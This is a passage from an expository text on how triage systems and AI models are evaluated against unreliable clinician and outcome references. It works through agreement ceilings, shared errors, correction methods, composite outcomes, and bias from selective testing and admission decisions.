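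The ceiling rises if the tester asks three nurses and uses the majority answer. Level 3 receives at least two of the three votes with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648. The same calculation gives 0.216 for level 2 and 0.028 for level 4. In the remaining 10.8% of draws, all three nurses differ and the tester drops the case. The best system still answers "level 3" and now scores 0.648 / 0.892, or about 73%. A fourth nurse drawn at random would match the majority about 51% of the time.

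With a very large panel, the most popular urgency level would win almost every vote, and the ceiling on the measured score would approach 100%. That level could still be wrong, because the tester would have learned nothing more about how waiting affects the man.

Over a whole test set, the ceiling is the average of max *p*(*k*) across the cases. Suppose nurses are unanimous on 70 of 100 cases and split 60/30/10 on the other 30. Two nurses then agree on 84% of cases, and the ceiling against a single nurse is 88%. A system could score 85%, three points below the ceiling, either by choosing the nurses' second most common level in ten of the contested cases or by making three mistakes on the unanimous cases, such as sending a patient with an obvious stroke to the back of the queue.

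### Scoring higher than clinicians agree

A model can agree with human raters more than they agree with each other, although researchers often describe agreement between raters as the upper limit for a machine. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated raters labelled each case positive or negative, with a probability that depended on a single variable. Both followed the same rule, so they disagreed only by chance. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 cases, half labelled by each rater, and then the model and both raters labelled 100 new cases. Over 100 repetitions, the model's kappa with the raters averaged about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the raters. The model did better because it gave the more probable label every time, like the system that always answers "level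 3".

In further simulations, the raters had different thresholds, so one said "positive" more readily. This widened the model's lead because it learned a threshold between the two, which put it closer to each rater than they were to each other. The lead shrank, and in some conditions disappeared, when the raters used a second variable that the researchers hid from the model. A triage program that reads only a typed complaint has the same disadvantage if the nurses can also see the patient's colour and breathing.

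Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems whose performance had already exceeded the agreement between their raters. They suspect that people still believe agreement limits performance partly because the two are correlated (0.48 in their first simulation). Low agreement therefore suggests that scores will be low, but it doesn't limit how high they can be.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which tests language models as judges of research questions in astronomy, reports a kappa of 0.17 between human readers and says that this figure "caps everything". That is fair if it means that nobody can validate a judge against labels this unstable. But the figure did not limit the models' scores, since every model in the study agreed with the expert reader more than the human readers agreed with one another.

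A system can exceed the agreement between clinicians without having better judgement. Suppose a full account of the risks would put the man with chest pain in level 2. The 30% of nurses who chose that level are right, but each of them matches a randomly drawn colleague only 30% of the time. A system that answers "level 3" matches 60% of the time, so it scores twice as high as the nurses who judged him correctly, because most nurses chose that level.

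### A perfect system and a fallible reference

We can calculate the ceiling on the measured score without assuming anything about how urgent a patient really is. But calculating how errors in the reference distort sensitivity and specificity requires assuming that every patient truly is or is not urgent. In triage this truth is imaginary. Establishing it would take someone who knew the exact expected harm of waiting and applied an agreed limit on acceptable risk.

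Let π be the share of patients who are truly urgent. Let *Se* and *Sp* be the system's true sensitivity and specificity, and *Se*ᵣ and *Sp*ᵣ those of the reference. Suppose also that the two err independently, so that among truly urgent patients the system is no likelier to miss the ones whom the reference misses, and likewise among non-urgent patients. The patients whom the reference calls urgent then consist of a share π*Se*ᵣ who are urgent and a share (1 − π)(1 − *Sp*ᵣ) who are not. The system calls a fraction *Se* of the truly urgent ones urgent, and a fraction 1 − *Sp* of the others. Its apparent sensitivity is therefore

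[π · *Se* · *Se*ᵣ + (1 − π)(1 − *Sp*)(1 − *Sp*ᵣ)] / [π · *Se*ᵣ + (1 − π)(1 − *Sp*ᵣ)]

and by the same reasoning its apparent specificity is

[(1 − π) · *Sp* · *Sp*ᵣ + π(1 − *Se*)(1 − *Se*ᵣ)] / [(1 − π) · *Sp*ᵣ + π(1 − *Se*ᵣ)]

Suppose we test a perfect system on 10,000 patients, 5% of them urgent, against a reference with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The reference finds 400 of the 500 urgent patients and wrongly calls 475 of the 9,500 non-urgent patients urgent.

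| | Reference: urgent | Reference: non-urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System: urgent** | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| **System: non-urgent** | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| **Total** | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

The apparent sensitivity is 400 / 875, or about 46%, and the apparent specificity is 9,025 / 9,125, or about 99%. The system under-triaged no one, but this sensitivity would suggest that it under-triaged more than half of all urgent patients. The 475 apparent misses are people with minor complaints whom the reference wrongly rated as urgent.

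For a perfect system, apparent sensitivity equals the positive predictive value of the reference, which falls when urgent patients are rare. If 30% of the patients were urgent, the same system and the same reference would give an apparent sensitivity of 87%. A panel of clinicians could therefore be an adequate reference in a department where many patients are urgent, but too unreliable for testing an app used by the general public, where few are.

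An unreliable reference also makes systems look more alike than they are. In the 5% example, a mediocre system with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90% has an apparent sensitivity of 42%. That is only four points below the perfect system's, although the mediocre system misses one urgent patient in five and the perfect system misses none. Apparent specificity still separates them, at 89% against 99%, but a tester concerned with missed emergencies would be looking at sensitivity.

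### Errors that the system and the reference share

Errors in the reference lower the measured score if they are independent of the system's errors. If the system and the reference make the same errors, the score can be too high. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) works through both cases with 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. The system correctly classifies 80% of both the positives and the negatives, and the reference correctly classifies 90% of each.

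| | True value | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 74% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| Specificity | 80% | 79% | 89% |
| Positive predictive value | 31% | 35% | 65% |

In the last column, the system is wrong on every case where the reference is wrong. It makes 200 errors in all, but the test counts the 100 it shares with the reference as correct. Foody then tries a classifier no more accurate than a coin toss, with a reference that is wrong on 30% of cases, all of which the classifier also gets wrong. By the same arithmetic, the classifier's accuracy would appear to be 80%. Its correlation with the reference was as high as 0.65, although its correlation with the truth would be zero.

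Even a much weaker overlap between a test's errors and the reference's can inflate the test's score. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which the reference finds only half of the patients with the disease but raises no false alarms. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% scores 80% if its errors are independent of the reference's. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients with the disease, the new test scores 96%, because the reference also misses most of the patients it misses.

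A triage model can easily share the errors of the reference used to score it. Suppose the nurses at one hospital tend to underrate infections in old people, who often have no fever. A developer trains a model on the levels these nurses assigned, and the model learns to do the same. If the developer then tests it on other patients triaged by the same nurses, every infection that both underrate counts as a success. A rival system that recognised these infections would lose points for over-triage. The usual precaution of keeping test patients out of the training data does not help, because the labels in both sets contain the same mistake.

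Different clinicians may still share the system's errors if they work from the same incomplete information. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for infections at the roots of teeth, discusses experts who label the same X-ray that the software reads. It separates three properties of a reference: whether the experts reached it without the system's input data, how accurate it is, and whether it concerns the condition the system claims to detect. Experts who label the X-ray can show whether the software finds dark areas, but not whether it finds infections. Similarly, nurses who assign levels from the typed note that a chatbot received can show whether the chatbot reads notes as nurses do, but both will miss that a patient is grey and sweating if the note omits it.

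*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) is more hopeful and proves that accuracy against pooled human labels can be a lower bound on accuracy against the truth. This guarantee must depend on assumptions about the errors. In Foody's example of shared errors, measured accuracy is 90% and true accuracy is 80%, so measured accuracy is not a lower bound.

### Correcting for the reference's errors

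A tester who knows how often the reference errs can try to recover the system's true performance by working backwards from the measured score. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared two published methods for doing so. When errors were independent, the better method recovered the true values in simulations, but it could produce impossible results, below 0% or above 100%, where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the condition. When errors were correlated, both methods failed unless the correlation was slight. The methods also disagreed widely on a clinical data set of 261 patients, where one raised an uncorrected sensitivity of 65% to 89% and the other lowered it to 50%.

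The perfect system in the 5% example shows how much a small error in the reference's assumed specificity can distort the correction. Using the true specificity of 95% gives the right sensitivity, 100%, but assuming 96% gives 80%, and assuming 94% gives 135%. Few people could say to within one percentage point how often a panel of nurses over-triages. Estimates of a reference's accuracy usually come from earlier studies that compared it with a better reference, which does not exist for urgency.

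*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* corrects for an unreliable reference using kappa, a measure of agreement that testers can calculate by having several experts interpret the same cases. The correction accounts for inconsistency between experts but not for mistakes they all make, because shared mistakes don't lower kappa.

A more modest use of the formulas is to show how far a result depends on the reference. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for strokes on head scans, recalculated its results for nine combinations of assumed reference sensitivity (95 to 99%) and specificity (97 to 99.9%). It also drew 50,000 random combinations and discarded those that implied a negative number of patients. A triage study would have to allow for a much less accurate reference. The resulting range might be too wide to be useful, though it would still be more informative than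 a single figure.

### Correction for attenuation

Some studies ask clinicians to score urgency, say from 0 to 100, instead of assigning a level, and report how closely a system's scores correlate with theirs. Random error in the clinicians' scores weakens the correlation, an effect called attenuation. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for it in 1904.

The correction treats each clinician's score *Y* as the sum of a true score *T* and a random error *E*. Reliability is the share of the variation in *Y* that comes from *T*, or Var(*T*) / Var(*Y*). If two clinicians' errors are unrelated and equally large, the correlation between their scores equals the reliability. A system that reproduced *T* exactly would correlate with one clinician at

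Cov(*T*, *Y*) / (SD(*T*) · SD(*Y*)) = SD(*T*) / SD(*Y*) = √reliability

where SD is the standard deviation. With a reliability of 0.6 the result is √0.6, or about 0.77. As with the percentages, a system can agree with a clinician (0.77) better than two clinicians agree with each other (0.6). Averaging three clinicians raises the reliability to 0.82 and the cap to 0.90.

The observed correlation between the system's scores and a clinician's equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the system always gives the same patient the same score, its reliability is 1. An observed correlation of 0.62 with a clinician whose reliability is 0.6 then corresponds to a true correlation of 0.62 / √0.6, or about 0.80.

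This holds only if the clinicians' errors are unrelated to the true score and to the system's errors. If the system was trained on the same clinicians' scores, its errors may be correlated with theirs, which would make the corrected correlation too high. The reliability must also be estimated on patients similar to those in the evaluation. Clinicians look more reliable in a sample that mixes cardiac arrests with sore throats than in one made up of borderline cases, because *T* varies more. Triage levels are ranks, so treating them as numbers assumes that the step from level 1 to level 2 equals the step from 4 to 5, which may not be true. A kappa of 0.6 also cannot automatically be treated as a reliability of 0.6, since kappa changes with the choice of weights.

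Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, passes on the psychologist Paul Muchinsky's cautions about the correction. It can help show whether a correlation is low because of measurement error or because the two things are unrelated, but it does not improve the measurements or their predictive power. Corrected correlations are also not directly comparable with uncorrected ones and are unsuitable for significance tests.

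Two limits matter particularly for triage. The "true score" in this model is whatever clinicians would say on average, including any prejudice they share. Correlation also ignores constant shifts, so a system that rated every patient 20 points less urgent than the clinicians did could correlate with them perfectly while making everyone wait too long.

### Eleven consultants, eleven models

Disagreement between clinicians also affects programs trained on their labels. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, trained a separate model on each of 11 intensive-care consultants' labels at a Glasgow hospital. The consultants had all labelled the same 60 records, each showing one patient's heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level, oxygen supply and doses of two drugs at one moment. They rated severity rather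 than urgency, answering "How ill is the patient?" on a scale from A (stable with little support) to E (extreme values and heavy support).

The researchers then ran the 11 models on 2,600 records from another intensive-care database. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed somewhat more about the patients who died (kappa 0.267 across all 11) than about those who left alive (0.174).

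All the models were trained on the same 60 records with the same learning method, so most of the difference between them comes from the labels. It is less certain how much of that difference reflects settled differences of opinion between consultants. With so few records, changing a handful of labels can change what a model learns, so a single consultant who labelled the records twice might also have produced two models that disagreed.

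Sylolypavan and colleagues also checked the models against what happened to the patients, counting A as a prediction of discharge and E as a prediction of death. The models were right on 15 to 50% of the records. This is a harsh test, because the consultants were not trying to predict death within the hour, and a patient in category E can survive. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants was right on 25% of the records, a lower score than six of the individual models achieved.

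A majority vote of the consultants whose labels were easiest for a model to reproduce did better, at 44%, and Sylolypavan and colleagues recommend selecting experts this way before seeking a consensus. But labels that follow a simple rule are easy to reproduce even if the rule is a bad one. The model built from the most easily reproduced consultant's labels recognised 7 of the 1,300 deaths.

### How contested cases hide weak performance

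*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that uncertain labels can make a weak and a strong performer look alike. It models an expert as a biased coin that lands on the majority answer with probability *p*, the share of experts who gave that answer. The expert's expected accuracy is then *p*. If nine experts in ten agree on every case, another expert has a 99% chance of scoring at least 80 out of 100. If six in ten agree, that chance is about 1 in 60,000. If only five in ten agree on yes-or-no questions, the expert's expected score is no better than that of someone who guesses.

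They tested this on 500 chest X-rays. The reference was the majority vote of five radiologists, and they scored three other radiologists and several AI models against it using F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and runs from 0 to 1. The table gives results for Google's Gemini 3 on two findings, broken down by how the five radiologists voted.

| Finding and vote | X-rays | Gemini 3, F1 | Radiologists, F1 |
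|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, all votes | 500 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Enlarged heart, 3–2 | 142 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Enlarged heart, 5–0 | 162 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Tubes and other devices, all votes | 500 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Tubes and other devices, 3–2 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Tubes and other devices, 5–0 | 345 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

For enlarged hearts, the F1 gap between the model and the radiologists grows from 0.02 overall to 0.35 on the 162 X-rays where all five radiologists were unanimous. This is the most striking figure in the paper but also one of the least reliable, because only six of those X-rays (about 4%) were positive, and with so few positives, a few false alarms lower F1 substantially. The model's accuracy was six points below the radiologists' overall and seven points below on the unanimous cases, so looking only at unanimous cases revealed almost no additional gap in accuracy. The result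 for tubes and other devices is more reliable, because nearly half of the 345 unanimous X-rays were positive. On those 345, the radiologists were almost perfect and the model was far behind, although it had matched them on the contested X-rays.

Elangovan and colleagues also address the simulations in which a model outperformed its raters, arguing that a model can easily do so by chance when labels are this uncertain. Chance could explain the result of a single small test, but not an advantage that persisted on average over 100 repetitions. The ceiling calculation shows that the advantage comes from picking the likeliest answer every time, whereas a clinician in this example follows the majority 60% of the time. The coin model does not account for a system that always picks the likeliest answer. Elangovan and colleagues' main point still holds, because a system can pick the likeliest answer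 in contested cases without being competent in clear ones.

They recommend reporting results separately by level of agreement whenever overall scores fall below about 80%, along with the number of cases and the share of positives in each group. They would also treat an adjudicator's ruling as one more opinion, not as certain. In triage, separate results would show whether a system fails on obvious emergencies, but would be less informative about patients on the border between levels 2 and 3, where nurses disagree and a wrong decision can still do harm.

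### Systems "within the human range"

A system whose agreement with the reference falls within the range that clinicians achieve is not necessarily as good as a clinician, though developers often claim it is. The intensive-care study contains a counterexample, although it compares models with each other. The models trained on the labels of consultants 7 and 9 were right almost equally often.

| Model | Correct overall | Recognised as leaving alive | Recognised as dying |
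|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant 7 | 34.6% | 900 of 1,300 | 0 of 1,300 |
| Consultant 9 | 35.0% | 556 of 1,300 | 354 of 1,300 |

Neither is a good model, but anyone who wanted a warning that a patient was dying could use only the second.

The same can happen between a nurse and a triage system. Suppose each matches the reference on 85 of 100 patients. The nurse over-triages 12 and under-triages 3, while the system over-triages 3 and under-triages 12. Despite equal agreement with the reference, the system leaves four times as many patients waiting too long. This difference still matters if the reference is a panel's opinion, but some of those 12 patients may not be under-triaged, so the cases are worth reviewing individually.

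Rare errors barely change the score. Suppose that in a test with 1,000 patients, the clinicians and the system each match the reference 75% of the time. Ten of the system's 250 mismatches are patients with heart attacks whom it put in the lowest urgency level, a mistake none of the clinicians made. Correcting all ten would raise its score by one percentage point, far less than the usual spread between clinicians.

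The range of clinicians' scores is a poor standard when clinicians disagree widely. Its lower end is the score of whichever clinician matched the reference least, so adding a careless or badly trained clinician to the study makes the standard easier for the system to meet. The system's mistakes may also be more uniform than those of a group of clinicians. If one nurse in five overlooks a certain kind of stroke, a patient who comes back the next day will probably see a nurse who recognises it. A system that overlooks it may do so for every patient in every hospital that uses it.

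Statistical methods that keep all the clinicians' answers avoid some of the distortion caused by using a single reference answer. Testers still need to report under-triage and over-triage separately, with the size of each error. They also need to include enough cases that every clinician would call an emergency, because a system that recognises all 20 such cases in a test could still miss up to 14% of them in practice, at 95% confidence.

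## Later outcomes as the reference

Evaluators who distrust clinicians' opinions can check what happened to the patients instead. If a nurse told a patient to wait and he was in intensive care an hour later, that counts against her decision, regardless of what a panel would have said. Hospitals routinely record such events, so an evaluation based on outcomes can cover millions of visits.

Most research on emergency triage uses later outcomes as the reference. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 66 studies of 33 triage systems, and most of the studies used more than one reference standard.

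| Reference standard | Studies |
|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 47 |
| Length of stay in the department | 27 |
| Resources used | 14 |
| Admission to intensive care | 13 |
| Death in the department | 12 |
| Expert opinion | 9 |
| Cost of the visit | 8 |

Expert opinion ranks low partly because the review left out studies based on written cases. But *Five-level emergency triage systems*, by Kuriyama, Urushidani and Nakayama, found a similar preference. Of the 57 studies it covered, 48 compared triage levels with something measured in the emergency department and 13 with something measured after admission, while only 12 checked agreement with a set of standard criteria.

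Death is unambiguous but rare. In the studies that reported it, about 0.2% of adults and fewer than 0.01% of children died in the department. Admission is common, but it doesn't necessarily show how soon a patient needed care. A woman with a broken hip will be admitted whether a doctor sees her after ten minutes or two hours. Length of stay and cost depend so much on the department that the 2019 review did not use them to compare triage systems.

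Only the Canadian, Manchester and American scales had enough studies with the same reference to compare. Sensitivity, the share of intensive-care patients whom nurses had put in the top two levels, ranged from 0.58 to 0.88 in adults and from 0.71 to 0.93 in children. Specificity, the share of discharged patients whom nurses had put in the lower levels, ranged from 0.64 to 0.98 in adults and from 0.69 to 0.96 in children. The results varied too much for Zachariasse and colleagues to average them, and no scale was clearly better than the others. A hospital that adopts one of these scales therefore can't tell from the literature whether its nurses will miss 12% or 42% of adult intensive-care patients.

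### The Manchester study's composite

A composite outcome counts a patient as urgent if any one of several events occurs. This catches more kinds of emergency than a single event, but the most common event can dominate the composite. In one year at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, 43 of 25,583 emergency patients died in the department, 438 went to intensive care and 6,914 were admitted to the hospital, so a composite of all three would be almost the same as admission alone.

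Zachariasse and colleagues avoided this in the Manchester study of 288,663 visits by sorting events into three categories. They wanted a reference that was independent of triage, used objective items and applied to patients with any complaint. They found none in the literature, so they asked a neurologist, a trauma surgeon, an intensive-care physician, a cardiologist, an emergency physician and a paediatrician to select and combine items from earlier references. The resulting reference for adults was as follows.

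| Category | Matching Manchester levels | Any one of these events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate, very urgent (0–10 minutes) | Very abnormal vital signs; no response, or response only to pain; death in the department; intensive or high-dependency care; emergency surgery within four hours |
| 2 | Urgent (60 minutes) | Intravenous drugs or fluids, or a nebuliser; hospital admission |
| 3 | Standard, non-urgent (120–240 minutes) | None of the above |

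This reference uses clinical opinion only once, when the panel decides which events belong in which category. A computer can then classify every patient, but it applies the panel's decisions even to patients they suit badly. For example, someone who arrives in severe pain and improves with tablets falls into category 3, although most triage scales treat severe pain as a reason to see a patient sooner.

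The triage nurses also influenced the reference because they decided which vital signs to measure, and the researchers counted any missing measurement as normal. Records included a heart rate for 74% of patients in category 1 but only 36% in category 3. Zachariasse and colleagues argue that patients without measurements are unlikely to be urgent, which is probably true of most of them. But if a nurse underestimates how ill a patient is and doesn't take his pulse, the record will lack the measurement that would have shown the mistake.

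| Hospital and age group | Matched reference | Over-triage | Under-triage | Sensitivity for category 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasmus MC, adults | 61.6% | 26.9% | 11.5% | 0.47 |
| Maasstad, Rotterdam, adults | 49.7% | 44.0% | 6.2% | 0.72 |
| Fernando Fonseca, Lisbon, adults | 51.7% | 34.3% | 14.1% | 0.87 |
| Erasmus MC, children | 50.2% | 44.0% | 5.8% | 0.65 |
| Maasstad, children | 46.0% | 50.3% | 3.8% | 0.66 |
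| Fernando Fonseca, children | 59.6% | 36.9% | 3.5% | 0.83 |

Among adults, the Lisbon hospital has both the most under-triage and the highest sensitivity. This is possible because sensitivity concerns only category 1, which was very small there. The confidence intervals imply that category 1 contained several hundred of Lisbon's 177,705 adults, compared with well over 1,000 of the 19,398 at Erasmus MC. Nearly all of Lisbon's 24,981 under-triaged adults must therefore have come from category 2. They received a drip, a nebuliser or a bed after a nurse had put them in one of the two lowest levels. The data don't show whether the longer wait hurt any of them.

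Lisbon's category 1 was small partly because many people there bring minor complaints to the emergency department and partly because of the gaps in the hospital's records. When the researchers counted only death or intensive care, which all three hospitals recorded, adult sensitivity was 0.80, 0.86 and 0.84, and most of the difference between the hospitals disappeared. Of the patients who died or went to intensive care, nurses had still put 14 to 20% of the adults and 9 to 34% of the children in the lower three levels.

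### A third of American patients "mistriaged"

The largest study of the Emergency Severity Index covers 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (2023), Sax, Warton and colleagues wrote rules for inferring from the electronic record whether the nurse had chosen the correct level. Five emergency physicians and three nurses agreed on lists of treatments and events, ranked by how critical they were. A level 1 event is a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival, such as putting the patient on a ventilator, or death in the department. Level 2 includes the same interventions later in the stay and a second list of critical drugs.

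| Nurse's level | Under-triage if the patient had | Over-triage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Fewer than two kinds of resource and no level 1 or 2 event |
| 2 | A level 1 event | Fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 3 | A level 1 or 2 event | Fewer than two kinds of resource |
| 4 | More than one kind of resource, any listed event or admission | No resources |
| 5 | Any resource, any listed event or admission | – |

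By these rules, nurses over-triaged 28.9% of patients and under-triaged 3.3%. They assigned level 1 or 2 to 65.9% of the patients who had a level 1 or 2 event. The serious misses included stroke patients who were assigned to level 4 but needed clot-dissolving drugs.

The figure of a third depends heavily on what counts as an error. Sax and colleagues also counted "meaningful" errors, such as assigning level 3 to a patient who then needed a critical intervention or who went home without using any resources, and found them in about 8% of visits. Estimates of mistriage in earlier studies of the index, which used other definitions, ranged from 12 to 45%.

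A nurse can also follow the index correctly and still be wrong under these rules. Suppose a woman arrives with a sudden, severe headache. She could be bleeding into her brain, so the nurse assigns her to level 2, following the index's second step, which puts high-risk patients there whatever resources they will need. Her scan is normal and she goes home. Because she used only one kind of resource, she counts as over-triaged under the rules. Sax and colleagues acknowledge that pain, distress and confusion are hard to capture from records.

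The case of the man with chest pain shows a different weakness in the rules. He has an electrocardiogram and blood tests, which count as two kinds of resource, and he receives no critical treatment. Levels 2 and 3 are then both correct, so the rules can't settle the choice the nurse hesitated over.

Sax and colleagues checked their rules against more than 400 patient records, repeating the process until the reviewers agreed with the rules over 90% of the time. On a further 200 records, which the reviewers assessed without seeing the rules' classifications, agreement was 96%. But the reviewers were the eight clinicians who had written the definitions, and they read complete records. Their agreement shows that the program applies the definitions as intended. Other clinicians who knew only what the nurse knew might have judged many of the cases differently.

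### Severe illness that can wait

Death and admission depend more on severity than on urgency. Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van wegen et al*, discusses a study that compared deaths in hospital among patients in the least urgent level of three scales. The figure was 12.4% for the Dutch national scale, 6.3% for the Manchester system and 0.8% for the American index. The researchers took this as a sign that the American index carried less risk of under-triage. They may be right, but the percentages don't distinguish deaths that earlier treatment would have prevented from those it wouldn't. A man with terminal cancer and a blocked catheter, for example, can safely wait two hours and still die on the ward a week later.

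The opposite case is an emergency that never threatens life. *Comparing complaint-based triage scales and early warning scores*, the Amsterdam study that reported that its outcomes reflect severity, gives two examples. In acute angle-closure glaucoma, pressure in the eye rises suddenly and can destroy sight. In compartment syndrome, swelling inside a limb cuts off the blood supply to the muscle. Both need rapid treatment, but the patient's pulse and blood pressure may be normal. A reference based on deaths and intensive-care admissions would usually classify these patients as non-urgent.

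The Amsterdam study compared an early warning score with a triage scale using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a more urgent score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across 12,317 visits, the early warning score had an AUC of 0.70 for death within 30 days, against 0.60 for the triage scale. For admission, the figures were 0.65 and 0.60.

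The researchers then looked at patients on whom the two methods disagreed. Nurses had put 120 patients in the most urgent level although their early warning score was zero. Of these, 34% were later admitted and 2% died, both below average, and *Comparing complaint-based triage scales and early warning scores for emergency department triage* concludes that the early warning score captured their urgency better. That conclusion assumes that urgent patients are admitted or die. People with normal vital signs and a threatened eye or limb would be in this group, and good triage would produce a low death rate among them.

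### Treatment changes the outcome

Prompt treatment can prevent the event that would have marked a patient as urgent, which makes good triage look worse than it is.

Suppose 1,000 patients are truly urgent, and 5% of those treated promptly go to intensive care, compared with 40% of those treated late. The nurses recognise 900, who are treated promptly, and miss 100, who are treated late. So 45 of the recognised patients and 40 of the missed patients go to intensive care. A tester who uses intensive care as the reference counts only these 85 patients as urgent and calculates the nurses' sensitivity as 45/85, or 53%, when it is actually 90%.

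The tester then runs a program on the same records. It flags all 100 urgent patients whom the nurses missed and 700 of the 900 whom they caught, for a total of 800 out of 1,000. It therefore flags all 40 of the intensive-care patients whom the nurses missed and, on average, 35 of the 45 whom they caught.

| | Nurses | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients recognised | 900 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
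| Intensive-care patients recognised | 45 of 85 | 75 of 85 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 53% | 88% |
| Intensive-care admissions if it alone decided | 85 | 120 |

The program seems far better than the nurses, but using it in their place would send 35 more people to intensive care. Most of its 200 misses look harmless in the records because the nurses had caught those patients and got them treated. The example assumes that prompt treatment makes a very large difference. If prompt treatment made no difference, both apparent sensitivities would equal the true ones. The distortion will be small for outcomes that triage can hardly influence.

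The same problem can affect comparisons between AI models and conventional triage. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adult emergency patients and found an AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. In four studies that compared models directly with another method on the same patients, the models' AUCs were higher by 0.065 to 0.120. Models may well predict these events better, but a comparison with nurses whose decisions governed the patients' care is biased against the nurses. Ashour and El-Banna caution that a higher AUC does not establish superiority at the threshold a hospital would use, or better outcomes for patients.

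References based on resources can be biased in the opposite direction. A doctor who sees "level 2" on a chart may order more tests than she would for the same patient at level 4, and those tests then count as evidence that level 2 was correct. In *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, Brooks quotes Jeremiah Hinson, a co-director of emergency data science at Johns Hopkins, on research suggesting that over-triage may lead doctors to overuse resources, including hospital admission. If so, the Californian study's over-triage figure of 28.9% could be too low, because some over-triaged patients would have received enough tests to make their level look right.

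Triage software can create the same loop. The tool at Johns Hopkins, as Brooks describes it, estimates a patient's chances of admission, of intensive care or death, and of surgery or another procedure, then converts them into a recommended triage level. Most hospitals that use it let nurses depart from the recommendation by at most one level. If the recommendation influences who gets tests and beds, later records are no longer an independent check on the tool.

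### Admission depends on who decides

Doctors decide whom to admit, so using admission as the reference brings back the clinical judgement that outcomes were supposed to avoid. Sax and colleagues cite research showing that emergency doctors can differ twofold in how often they admit patients and how many resources they use. Hospitals differ more, with the share of emergency patients admitted ranging from 5% to 62% in the 2019 meta-analysis's studies of the three main scales. Much of this variation reflects differences between patients, but bed numbers, local habits and the quality of care outside the hospital also play a part.

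Suppose two hospitals receive identical groups of 100 patients with chest pain, and the nurses in both assign all of them to level 2. The first hospital admits 50 overnight for observation. The second has a rapid clinic the next morning, so it admits only 25. The positive predictive value of the nurses' level 2 assignments for admission is 50% in the first hospital and 25% in the second, although the nurses made the same decisions about identical patients.

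Patients who seem similar on arrival can also have different chances of admission within one hospital. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched Black and White emergency patients by age, sex, main complaint and triage level. A Boston hospital admitted 37.7% of the White patients and 35.0% of the Black patients, and the pattern was similar at a Michigan hospital. The matching could not rule out every medical difference, but a reference based on admission would count a larger share of these White patients as urgent, whatever the reason for the gap.

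### Conditions found only in patients who are tested

Some outcomes appear in the records only if a clinician looked for them. Detecting a heart attack without dramatic symptoms requires a blood test, and detecting a bloodstream infection requires a culture. The decision to test therefore determines which patients can have a positive label, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Datasets often count untested patients as negative, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that such a label may mean only that the patient wasn't tested.

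Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 who are infected. Doctors test 50 of the infected patients in the first group and 40 in the second, and the tests are always accurate, so the records show only those infections. A program that flags all the infected patients and nobody else would have an apparent positive predictive value of 50% in the first group and 40% in the second. Adjusting the program to reduce these apparent false alarms would make it miss real infections, more of them in the group that doctors tested less.

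Chang and colleagues found small racial differences in testing among matched patients. In Boston, doctors ordered blood cultures for 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients. They ordered troponin, a blood test for heart damage, for 17.2% of White patients and 19.3% of Black patients. Chang and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data could learn that Black patients have fewer serious infections, when they have only been tested for them less often.

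Unequal testing doesn't by itself show which group has the wrong labels. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* (Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 3.7 million visits that ended in discharge with a diagnosis such as chest pain or fainting. Black patients were less likely than White patients to get related tests, but the researchers suggest that White patients may have had too many. Extra tests that find nothing wouldn't change the disease labels, but they would make White patients look more urgent on a reference that counts resources.

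Cost can also be a misleading reference because it depends on patients' access to care as well as their need for it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits a commercial program that predicted patients' future medical spending to find those who most needed extra care. White patients had better access to care and used more of it than equally sick Black patients, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The same objection applies to the eight triage studies that used cost as a reference, wherever access to care is unequal.

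The triage level influences who gets tested. A patient in level 5 may see a clinician for five minutes and leave without a blood test. If he had a serious infection, nobody will have recorded it, and the nurse's decision will look correct. Under-triage is therefore hardest to detect in the least urgent levels, where it is most dangerous.

### Knowledge that came after triage

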